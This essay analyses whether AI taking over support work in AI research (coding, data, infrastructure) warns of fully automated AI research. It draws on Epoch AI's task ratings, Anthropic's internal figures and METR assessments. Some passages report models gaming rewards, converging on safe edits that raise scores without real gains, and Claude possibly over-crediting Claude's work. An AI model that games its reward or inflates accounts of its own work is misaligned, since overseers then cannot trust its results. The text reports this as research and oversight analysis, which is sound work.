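# Automation of research support roles as an early warning sign for automated AI research

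## Support work in AI research and the claim that it will be automated first

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ people to choose research questions, design decisive experiments, interpret the results and decide what to pursue or drop. People in the field often call this research judgement "research taste". These companies also depend on support work, which consists of the engineering, data, operations and technician tasks that carry out or enable research someone else has chosen.

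AI systems now do part of both. Many people expect them to take over support work first. If so, the spread of automation through support work could give early warning of automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the whole research cycle, including research judgement, with little or no human involvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, gives two reasons to want such a warning. If AI research were automated, people would understand and control less of it, and they would have less time to respond to whatever it produced. Participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are, but broadly agreed that these scenarios justify preparing now.

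### One project, from idea to decision

Suppose a research scientist suspects that a model is weak at mathematics because its training text contains too many near-identical worked examples. To test this, the scientist plans to train two small models, one on the original text and one on the same text without the duplicates, and compare them on problems that neither has seen. If removing the duplicates makes the text much shorter, a difference in scores could come from the amount of text, so the experiment would not show whether the duplicates were the cause.

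A research engineer turns the plan into code that finds the duplicates, builds the two datasets and trains the models. The engineer may hand much of this to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps from a written request. Data annotators label sample pairs as duplicates or not and write new test problems. A company can also hire outside vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to supply training tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the best-known chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

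Training then needs a cluster, a large group of specialised chips in a data centre. Infrastructure operators schedule the job, keep the chips busy and restore service after a failure, while data-centre technicians replace broken parts. An engineer watches the run for signs of trouble, which takes skill on large runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as relying on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

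When the scores come back, the engineer plots them and the scientist works out what they mean. The scientist might find that the cleaned text helped with algebra but hurt geometry. Someone must then decide whether to repeat the test at a larger scale, change it or drop the idea. A larger test uses more experiment compute, the computing power available for testing research ideas rather than training the final model. Other projects need this compute too, so a research lead may make the decision. Whatever the outcome, the team uses it to come up with the next idea, and the cycle starts again.

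Researchers spend very different amounts of time on these steps. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their work. They described hypotheses and planning as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as equally important but much slower. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of one technique, sparse attention, which reduces the computation a model needs to relate parts of a text to each other.

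### Where the line runs, and where it blurs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building in a similar way. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. These categories closely but imperfectly match support work and research judgement. Anthropic counts executing a well-specified experiment as research, but it is support work because someone else has specified the experiment. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at this task.

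Engineers choose goals as well. Anthropic describes its employees moving from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. The last task is still engineering, but it takes much the same skill as choosing a research direction. In mid-2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals for both engineering and research.

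Job titles are a poor guide to which work is support and which is research. Owen's interviewees kept doing engineering as they became more senior and took on more planning. Debugging can also involve a lot of scientific reasoning. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. This was support work because an engineer had supplied the goal, but it required forming and testing hypotheses.

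The hardest cases arise when researchers use the results of code as evidence. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and being told that the attempt had failed. The failure could mean that the method does not work or that the agent made a mistake, and a researcher who cannot judge the implementation cannot tell which.

An experiment can still separate support work from research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives one AI model the role of Researcher, which proposes experiments and draws conclusions but may not write or run experiment code. A second model, the same in every trial, does the coding. The best Researcher, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the computing time of the best human experts to reach equal scores. The problems were already defined and gave quick feedback, so the result covers only part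 of research judgement, but it shows that AI can do some of that judgement as well as the support work.

### Tasks and jobs, assistance and automation

A job is a bundle of tasks, along with the context and relationships that connect them. An AI system might diagnose a failing server from its logs, but a technician would still have to go to the rack and replace the part. An annotator who labels text all day is more exposed to automation because that one task is nearly the whole job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains more generally that handling eight-hour test tasks does not mean an AI can do every eight-hour stretch of a professional's work. The test tasks suit someone new to a project, come mostly from software, and have clear success criteria that most jobs lack.

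AI assists with a task when a person still leads the work, as when an engineer writes a program with AI suggestions and checks each line. It automates the task when the engineer asks for the program and receives a working one without stepping in. There are degrees between the two, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) grades research tasks from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (full autonomy).

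Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied that scale to the company's own work. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, collaborated or did more on over 90%, and was fully autonomous in none. The automated share could therefore be reported as over 90%, about 26% or zero, depending on how much Claude must do for work to count as automated. The term is also ambiguous, since Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up the research, a far weaker condition than AI doing all of it.

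### The claim in three parts, and what would test it

The warning-sign claim is that AI will take over support work before research judgement, that the gap between the two will be long enough for people to act, and that anyone who sees support work become automated should expect automated AI research sooner than they did before.

The predicted order, with support work automated first, is the oldest part of the claim. All eight of Owen's interviewees in 2024 expected engineering to be the main driver of automation in AI research over the following five years, though they disagreed sharply about the pace. This order does not guarantee a long gap between the automation of support work and that of the rest of research. Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of research tasks, from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership, and warn that evidence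 about the top rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next.

The inference can fail even if the order and the gap both hold. An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely in a world heading for automated research than in one that is not. At the workshop, people who expected fast progress thought each automated task would speed up the automation of the next, while those who expected slow progress thought AI was automating tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid gains would only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner. Both groups can explain the same news about coding agents, and to that extent the news supports neither view over the other.

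A leading indicator is a measurable change that regularly comes before another change, early enough to act on. Economists can check a proposed recession indicator against decades of recessions. Nobody has yet seen automated AI research, so no such record exists, and the evidence has to come from particular tasks and companies, and from benchmarks for either support work or research.

The automation of support roles is a useful warning sign only if it happens before the automation of AI research, and with enough lead time between the two to respond. A company that needs six months to put new safeguards in place gains little from a sign that comes two months ahead.

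The warning sign should raise few false alarms, cases in which AI takes over support work but research judgement stays with people. Toner and colleagues describe one such future using Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall speed. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but progress still depends on people to devise new research programmes. The sign should also have few misses, cases in which automated research arrives without an earlier wave of support automation. Epoch AI suggests this could happen because future systems might advance by routes quite unlike human research, which a list of today's tasks would fail to capture.

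Finally, people have to see the sign in time, which depends heavily on the type of evidence. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as leading indicators, because a capability exists before anyone adopts it, and records of AI use inside companies as trailing ones. Hiring figures may lag even further, since AI could sideline employees before a company changes whom it hires or dismisses. But Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas.

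Secrecy can use up any remaining lead time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later.

### Four measures of progress

Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of the AI's success against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

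METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) had already reached that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A time horizon also doesn't translate directly into faster research. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that estimating the speedup would also require knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

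A capabilities index puts many benchmark scores on a single scale. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks. If the best score on such an index had been rising by 12 points a year, and a new model scored six points above the previous best after three months, the field would have made six months of progress in three.

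Labour uplift is the factor by which AI increases what a researcher gets done in a given time. It is easy to overstate. If AI produces a chart in one minute instead of sixty, but nobody needed the chart, the researcher has gained almost nothing, so METR (2026) separates "speed" from "value" in its survey of AI use. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through an example from Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift equal to the square root of eight, about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is closer to 2.5, because AI-written code may be wordier and some of it may be barely useful.

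Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed much to research. It is normally smaller than labour uplift, since researchers who work faster still have to wait for compute to run experiments. Under one formula that Kwa borrows, progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 yields an acceleration of about 1.77.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators found an acceleration of roughly two, meaning that a year's progress takes six months, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they considered most informative. The estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. According to Globaia's summary, the gain came mainly from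 AI helping human researchers, so a company can accelerate substantially while automated AI research is still some way off. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers would also have bought them more computing power.

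## Why engineering and data work may be automated before research judgement

The main reason to expect AI to take over support work first is how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Because every attempt needs a score, it is much easier to train a model on work that a computer can check in seconds than on work that takes a long experiment to judge.

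The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easier when people agree on what counts as a good solution, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score shows how good a solution is rather than only whether it passes. Code that comes with thorough tests has most of these properties. Once written, the tests can score any number of attempts. The essay's example of a task that is hard to verify is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Many scientific hypotheses also take much longer to test than to propose.

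The rule fits the history of AI benchmarks, but benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so few exist that could count against it. Measurements from training systems are better evidence. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents in which the agent's own work takes up most of each attempt. Checking the result adds little time on average, although a few checks are very slow. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for research agents in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. An agent can write many proposed solutions at once on shared chips, but each solution then has to train a model in its own computing environment. Running these experiments came to take up most of the resources used to train the agent.

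### Fixing a script and choosing an idea

Suppose an agent has to repair a training script that crashes on its second step. The reward could be one point if the repaired script completes 100 steps, the model's error falls and all the existing tests still pass, and zero otherwise. If this check takes three minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models, it uses a twentieth of a GPU-hour. A company can run thousands of these checks at once. *Sandman*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026), reports 3.1 million sandboxes, isolated environments where agents can run code, for 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks.

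Now suppose a team has five ideas that each improved a small model, and must choose one to try on a larger model. A good choice beats the other four at the larger scale, so scoring the choice properly requires running all five. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 149 experiments on using reinforcement learning to improve the coding of a seven-billion-parameter model. They took 60,672 hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, or about 407 hours each. At that rate, scoring one decision would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each of the five runs would take an eight-GPU machine roughly two days. The same computing time would be enough for about 40,000 checks of the repaired script. The difference is greater for the leading companies, whose models are much larger.

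Even then, the score is less reliable. The same experiment can give different results when repeated, and Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, dropped near-ties from their test data so that this noise would not decide the answer. An idea that helps one model may hurt another. Wang and colleagues tried a variation on Muon, a training algorithm, on a model whose standard recipe already included Muon. It made the model worse, although similar changes had mostly helped other models. And if a company can run only the idea it picked, it never finds out whether one of the other four would have done better.

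The contrast is clearest when a bug produces an error message. Three of Owen's interviewees thought such bugs might be easier for AI to fix than bugs where the code runs but misbehaves. A script with a silent bug can pass every test and earn the full reward. Some support work, such as replacing a broken part in a data centre, has no test suite. The argument therefore applies only to the support work that a computer can check.

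### Training data, clear goals and commercial incentives

Coding also has far more ready-made training material than research judgement. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed change to a project. When a project accepts one, the record often contains a description of the problem, a working solution and new tests. An AI agent can restore the project to its earlier state, get it running and use the tests to score new attempts at the problem. At Alibaba, Chen, Zhang and colleagues built 807,693 tasks from pull requests (*SWE-Universe*, 2026). However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a task of this kind can run correctly and still teach a model little, for instance because its instructions leave out something the tests require.

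Research decisions are less well recorded than engineering and data work. Published papers mostly describe ideas that worked, and Wang and colleagues urge researchers to record experiments that brought no improvement. AI companies also have private logs. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), a set of forum posts, points out that people do much support work by typing at a keyboard, so a company can record its own staff and train models to imitate them. The same logs would show which experiments researchers chose to run, but if a researcher chose one idea out of five, the logs might contain the result of only that one.

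Support tasks also usually have a clear goal, such as a script that runs or a dataset with no duplicates. Researchers often have to choose a direction before any checkable goal exists, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) observe in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. Later measures of success are poor substitutes. Citations, for example, take years to build up and partly reflect how well known the authors and their laboratory are.

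Companies also have commercial reasons to start with coding, because they can sell coding agents to other businesses and use the same agents to speed up their own research. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, every serious AI company wants to automate its own work, and especially attractive targets include turning instructions into code, running experiments, fixing small deployment problems and watching for anomalies. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and a company can readily produce training examples and rewards for them. It is harder to do this for judging research ideas, because evidence about which ideas are good is sparse and arrives long after the ideas themselves.

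But this incentive extends beyond engineering. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September and that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. Once coding no longer slows research down, companies have good reason to move money and talent to whatever still does, which makes a long gap between automating engineering and automating research judgement less likely.

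### How AI took over part of the data work

One common way to train a chatbot starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its predictions as the chatbot's reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that the human labels are expensive.

Owen cites two developments from 2022 as early examples of AI contributing to AI research. One is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. These judgements replaced human labels about harmful content. The other is synthetic data, training material that a model produces. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program keeps only the solutions that reach the known answer. By 2024, developers were using synthetic data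 to train leading models.

Both methods work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as we would expect from the verifiability argument. People still write the principles, and they also have to confirm that the model's labels are good when no program can check the answer.

Agents now build many of the tasks on which other agents train. Building them by hand is impractical at the scale required, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). At DeepSeek, agents set up the tasks, while researchers maintain the rules and built the platform that checks the results. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that produced over 100,000 coding tasks in 12 programming languages. Its developers raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%, so over 40% still failed. AI also does some of the checking, as when an agent wrote deliberately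 faulty solutions for the Beam model to see whether the tests would catch them.

### What eight researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviewees made their forecasts well before coding agents could do most engineering. Four of the eight had helped develop leading companies' models or major open-source ones. The table shows how Owen sorted research tasks based on their answers.

| Ease of automation | Tasks | Main reasons |
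|---|---|---|
| Easier | Writing a first version of an experiment, debugging, monitoring training runs | Takes a lot of time, and is often repetitive or fairly easy to check |
| Unclear | Detailed experiment plans, improving speed and memory use, organising training across many machines | Interviewees disagreed about how formulaic planning is, and training data leaves out many details of large clusters |
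| Harder | High-level planning, analysing results | Needs deep reasoning in new situations |

The middle row shows why support work should not all be treated alike. One interviewee spent much of their time on large-cluster computing problems that a typical research paper would never mention, so a model trained on public text would learn little about them.

One interviewee estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Since planning is quick by comparison, AI could take over the tasks that fill most of a researcher's time while leaving the most important decisions to the researcher.

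Owen also showed the interviewees two engineering tests. In one, an AI had to replace part of a model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it had to fix a timing bug in GPU code. Six of the eight thought AI able to do one or both kinds of work would significantly automate their jobs, in some cases replacing half or more of their hours. The other two thought real research depended on harder, more open-ended problems. One of them expected automating the first kind of work to save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

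These are the opinions of eight people, and most of them underestimated how fast engineering would change. Six expected that over the next five years AI would mainly assist them and would not fully automate any significant task. The two most optimistic thought that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a written description. At Anthropic, Claude was doing this about two years later.

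### Whether experiment records can teach judgement

Past experiments could weaken the verifiability argument. If a company already knows which of two old ideas worked better, it can ask a model to choose between them and then instantly score the model's choice.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading general models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas. A system that included a model trained on 6,000 past pairs did better, with 63.6% accuracy on 35 ideas that recruited researchers had tested. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train much smaller models, with eight billion parameters, to make the same kind of choice.

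Wang and colleagues gathered 2,653 experiment records from nine research settings. They gave a language model past records and asked it to predict the effects of changes it had not seen. They then compared its ranking of the changes with the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five settings, the average score rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models scored 0.64 with records, slightly above the strongest model's 0.62 without them. Lack of evidence limited the predictions more than lack of reasoning ability did.

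The records took 171,862 GPU-hours to produce, or about a week's work for a thousand GPUs, which a leading AI company can easily supply. Records from other settings also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 when the model saw no results from the setting in question. But this part of the study covered only similar models with roughly 100 to 190 million parameters, so it does not show that small experiments predict what will happen in very large models, where a wrong choice costs the most.

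Such predictions can already save computing time. Foster and colleagues had a research agent write 15 candidate solutions at each step and used a language model to pick which one to run. The agent took about 15 hours to reach the performance that otherwise took it 24. Yang and colleagues used predicted results as rewards while training research agents and actually ran only about 10% of the groups of attempts. Training was three to four times faster, and the results were at least as good as with standard training.

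Training on real experimental results can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for proposing ideas that improved the training of a small language model. Each idea ran on eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so scoring a batch of 128 ideas occupied 1,024 GPUs. The average idea got better, but the best idea did not. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The model had raised its average reward by relying on these safe changes, but research often depends on one exceptional idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how automated research loops can similarly settle on edits that reliably improve the score even when the underlying system has not improved.

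In all these experiments, people had already chosen the goal, such as lower error or faster output. Ranking ideas against a fixed goal is the part of research judgement most like engineering. Experiment records help less with choosing the goal, because they contain no score for that choice.

### Whether judgement comes as a by-product

Companies might not need to train models separately for research judgement. Tong and colleagues trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model reached 82.7% accuracy, up from 69.7% before this training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and on computer science papers it scored 87.5%, compared with 83.5% for the trained model.

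This suggests that general training can produce some research judgement. However, the papers in this test dated from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4 may instead have learned from later text which ones became influential. Its training also covered much more than engineering, so the result cannot show that coding skill was the cause.

Interviews with human researchers give a more direct reason to expect a link between engineering skill and research judgement. Two of Owen's interviewees said researchers need to know the details of an implementation. One thought that writing the code yourself and seeing every decision you have to make was part of doing good research. An agent that has debugged thousands of experiments might learn something similar, though none of these studies tests that.

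Clark gives a different reason to expect a short gap. AI progress may not need much original judgement because, in Clark's view, most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI that had mastered engineering could then keep improving AI without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them. A company with five ideas could also replace some judgement by testing all of them instead of choosing one.

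Brute force uses a lot of compute, however, and Foster and colleagues point out that agents can propose far more experiments than there is compute to run. Automating engineering therefore makes good judgement about which experiments to run more valuable. It also produces more of the experiment records that could help a model learn that judgement. If learning from these records works at the scale of leading models, automating support work will help to automate research judgement. Support automation would then be a more reliable warning sign, but it would leave less time to act.

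## Rating how much of each research task AI now does

If AI takes over support work before research judgement, support tasks should be rated higher than judgement tasks on how much of the work AI does. They should also reach each level of the rating scale first.

Economists already study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. In the United States they usually start from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills that about 1,000 occupations require. They have used it to estimate how many workers have jobs that language models could heavily affect, and how much AI might add to economic growth.

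O\*NET is too coarse to test the predicted order. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 listed tasks. The first, as Epoch AI points out, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Repairing a crashed training script fits that description, and so does choosing which of five ideas to try on a larger model. A single rating for both would hide any difference in how much of each AI does. O\*NET is coarse because it has to cover the whole economy. Research that builds on it often aims for the same coverage, and the O\*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* concentrates on methods that work across all occupations.

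### Epoch AI's task list and scale

In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed a list of the tasks in AI research, modeled on O\*NET. Forecasters often extend trends that are easy to measure, such as growth in computing power or in time horizons. A task list would show them which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. For example, an AI that can adapt a small model to a new task may still be unable to coordinate five projects and a million lines of code when nobody has defined success.

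Epoch AI's researchers compiled over sixty tasks from published work and brainstorming. They sorted the tasks into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs. For example, Run might start with a benchmark and the software around it and end with final results. Run covers watching training runs and fixing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters healthy and busy, and keeping the systems that serve models to users stable.

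The researchers split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They tried to split tasks that need research taste into smaller parts, because people seem to disagree about these tasks. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves.

They then rated, from 0 to 5, how much current AI automates each task. The table illustrates the levels with one support task, writing code that removes duplicate examples from training text.

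| Rating | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer writes the code alone |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people work | The engineer asks AI for the name of a function |
| 2: Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI suggests lines of code and the engineer checks each one |
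| 3: Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI writes the matching code, and the engineer decides what counts as a duplicate and fits the code into the training system |
| 4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for a clean dataset, checks a sample and requests one change |
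| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI delivers a clean dataset and the team uses it |

Even at level 4, a person makes the request, so AI could lead every support task in a company while people still chose all the research.

### Looking for the order in the ratings

All of Run and most of Build are support work, while Decide is mostly research judgement. Design and Analyze contain both. Analyze, for example, includes plotting results, which is support work, and working out what they mean, which takes judgement. If support work is automated first, as predicted, ratings should be higher in Build and Run than in Decide.

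Epoch AI's essay introducing the list doesn't summarize the ratings by category. A single set of ratings also couldn't establish the order in which support and judgement tasks reach a given level. Higher scores for support tasks in June 2026 would be consistent with research judgement tasks catching up within months or never catching up. To measure the lead time, someone would have to rate the same tasks repeatedly and record when each group reached that level. If support tasks reached level 4 in June 2026 and judgement tasks reached it in March 2027, the lead time would be nine months.

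Evidence from Anthropic gives some support to the predicted order. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, published a series of steps of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on the third. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes this step as automated development in which people intervene only for exceptions. That sounds like level 4 or higher for software. A month later, Anthropic rated only about a quarter of its overall research and development at level 4. Cherny was not using Epoch AI's scale, so the two descriptions are only roughly comparable.

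AI's research judgement has also been improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If such choices make up much of daily research, as the article argues, AI may automate research soon after it automates support work.

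This experiment measured what Claude could do, whereas Epoch AI's scale also depends on how people use AI. Even after AI can make decisions as well as a research lead, the lead might keep making them out of habit, or because the company holds the lead responsible for the computing budget. The rating would then stay at 2 until the company changed its practice, when it could jump to 4 in a week. Anyone relying on the ratings for a warning would also need tests of what AI can do when people let it decide.

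### What Anthropic's 26% means

Anthropic has published the best-known results from the scale. Its own models rated Claude as leading 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The scale is one of three measurements Anthropic proposes for leading AI companies. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, so over 64% of it was at exactly level 3. In most of Anthropic's research and development, then, AI did large parts of the work while people made the decisions and put the parts together. Globaia's summary of METR's assessment describes a similar situation in the autumn, when AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important steps in training a model, although researchers saw "signs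 of life".

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks abrupt partly because the figure counts only work that has reached level 4. Suppose Claude was already collaborating on nearly everything in February, and many tasks were close to level 4. A modest improvement could then have moved a quarter of the work up to level 4 at once, while raising the average rating by only a quarter of a point. The change would still matter, because supervising an agent takes less human time than directing it closely. But it would not mean that AI had gone from doing almost none of the research to doing a quarter of it.

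Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart. When an engineer receives a clean dataset and asks for a looser definition of a duplicate, one rater may count that as correcting AI's work (level 4) and another as making the key decision (level 3). A more generous rater who moved one in ten of the level 3 tasks up to level 4 would raise the 26% to about 32%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. Anthropic's method has the added problem that Claude models are rating work done by Claude models. They might give Claude too much credit, perhaps because a log records everything an agent did but not the conversation in which a researcher worked out what to ask for. A newer model might also apply the scale differently, which would look like a change in the work. To check for both problems, a company could have people rate a sample without seeing the models' scores, and have old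 and new models rate the same logs.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them monitor measurements like these. These evaluators have less reason to favour the company, but they may still find the evidence ambiguous. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

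The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is also blurred. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve AI's work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If an engineer approves a change because the tests passed and another AI recommended it, the work counts as level 4, but the engineer has contributed very little. A company could therefore report no autonomous work even though some of its work was effectively autonomous. To detect this, Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without help from AI.

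### How an average can mislead

Suppose a project consists of ten tasks. AI leads eight support tasks, each rated 4, and assists with two judgement tasks, each rated 2. People must still do most of the work on the two judgement tasks before the project can be finished. Yet the average rating is 3.6, close to the 4 that the project would get if AI led every task.

Now suppose each support task needs one hour of a person's time and each judgement task needs eight. The project takes 24 hours of human work, of which 16 go on the two judgement tasks. The company could improve its AI in either of two ways:

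| | Average rating | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.6 | 24 |
| The eight support tasks rise to level 5 and need no human time | 4.4 | 16 |
| The two judgement tasks rise to level 4 and need one hour each | 4.0 | 10 |

Improving the support tasks raises the average twice as much but saves much less time. The average also treats every step on the scale as equal, although moving from 4 to 5 removes the person from the job and moving from 0 to 1 barely changes it.

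*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. This figure doesn't separate waits for research judgement, such as a decision about which experiment to run, from waits for routine approval, such as permission to use a file. Knowing the split would help forecasters, because a company can remove routine approvals much more easily than it can automate research decisions.

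Reporting separate figures for support work and research judgement would avoid the problem with averages, as would reporting the share of projects in which AI leads every task. In the example, that share stays at zero until both judgement tasks reach level 4.

### Which tasks to count, and how much each should weigh

A share such as 26% also depends on how the rater counts work. AI leads 80% of the tasks in the ten-task project, but those tasks take only eight of the 24 human hours, or 33%. If better AI cuts each support task from an hour to half an hour, AI's share falls to four of 20 hours, or 20%. Weighting tasks by current human hours can therefore make automation appear to decline as AI improves.

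Counting the tasks a team completes can cause the opposite error. Suppose a team does ten tasks a week and AI leads two of them, both charts. Once charts take almost no effort to make, the team asks for 20 more each week. AI now leads 22 of 30 tasks, or 73%, although people do the same research as before. A fixed list of tasks avoids this, but the result then depends on how its designers divided up the work. Combining the project's two judgement tasks into one would raise the average from 3.6 to about 3.8, and splitting them into four would lower it to about 3.3. This matters for Epoch AI's list because its researchers deliberately divided judgement tasks more finely.

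The source of the tasks can introduce another bias. Epoch AI suggests that companies could sort their internal records of AI use into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding what to run next. These records would show in detail how people use AI, but they would leave out work done without it. If AI leads 20 of 50 recorded tasks, its share appears to be 40%, but if researchers completed another 50 tasks in meetings or on whiteboards, the true share is 20%. Researchers probably do more of their judging than of their coding away from the computer, so records of AI use are likely to overstate how much research judgement AI has taken over.

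### New tasks and unfamiliar ways of doing research

Automation also changes which tasks exist. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. In response, employees have taken on monitoring groups of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing, which the study calls "meta-work".

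A task list written before this change would miss meta-work and so overstate how much of people's work AI had taken over. Some meta-work is support work, such as building a dashboard, but some is much closer to research judgement, such as deciding which of 50 agents' results to examine further. If automating support work creates more such decisions, people may spend more time on research judgement even as AI gets better at it.

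Other tasks may disappear without AI doing them. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising a project's main findings. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems might share their findings another way. The memo would then keep a low rating on the list even though nobody needed it, and the list would make research look less automated than it was.

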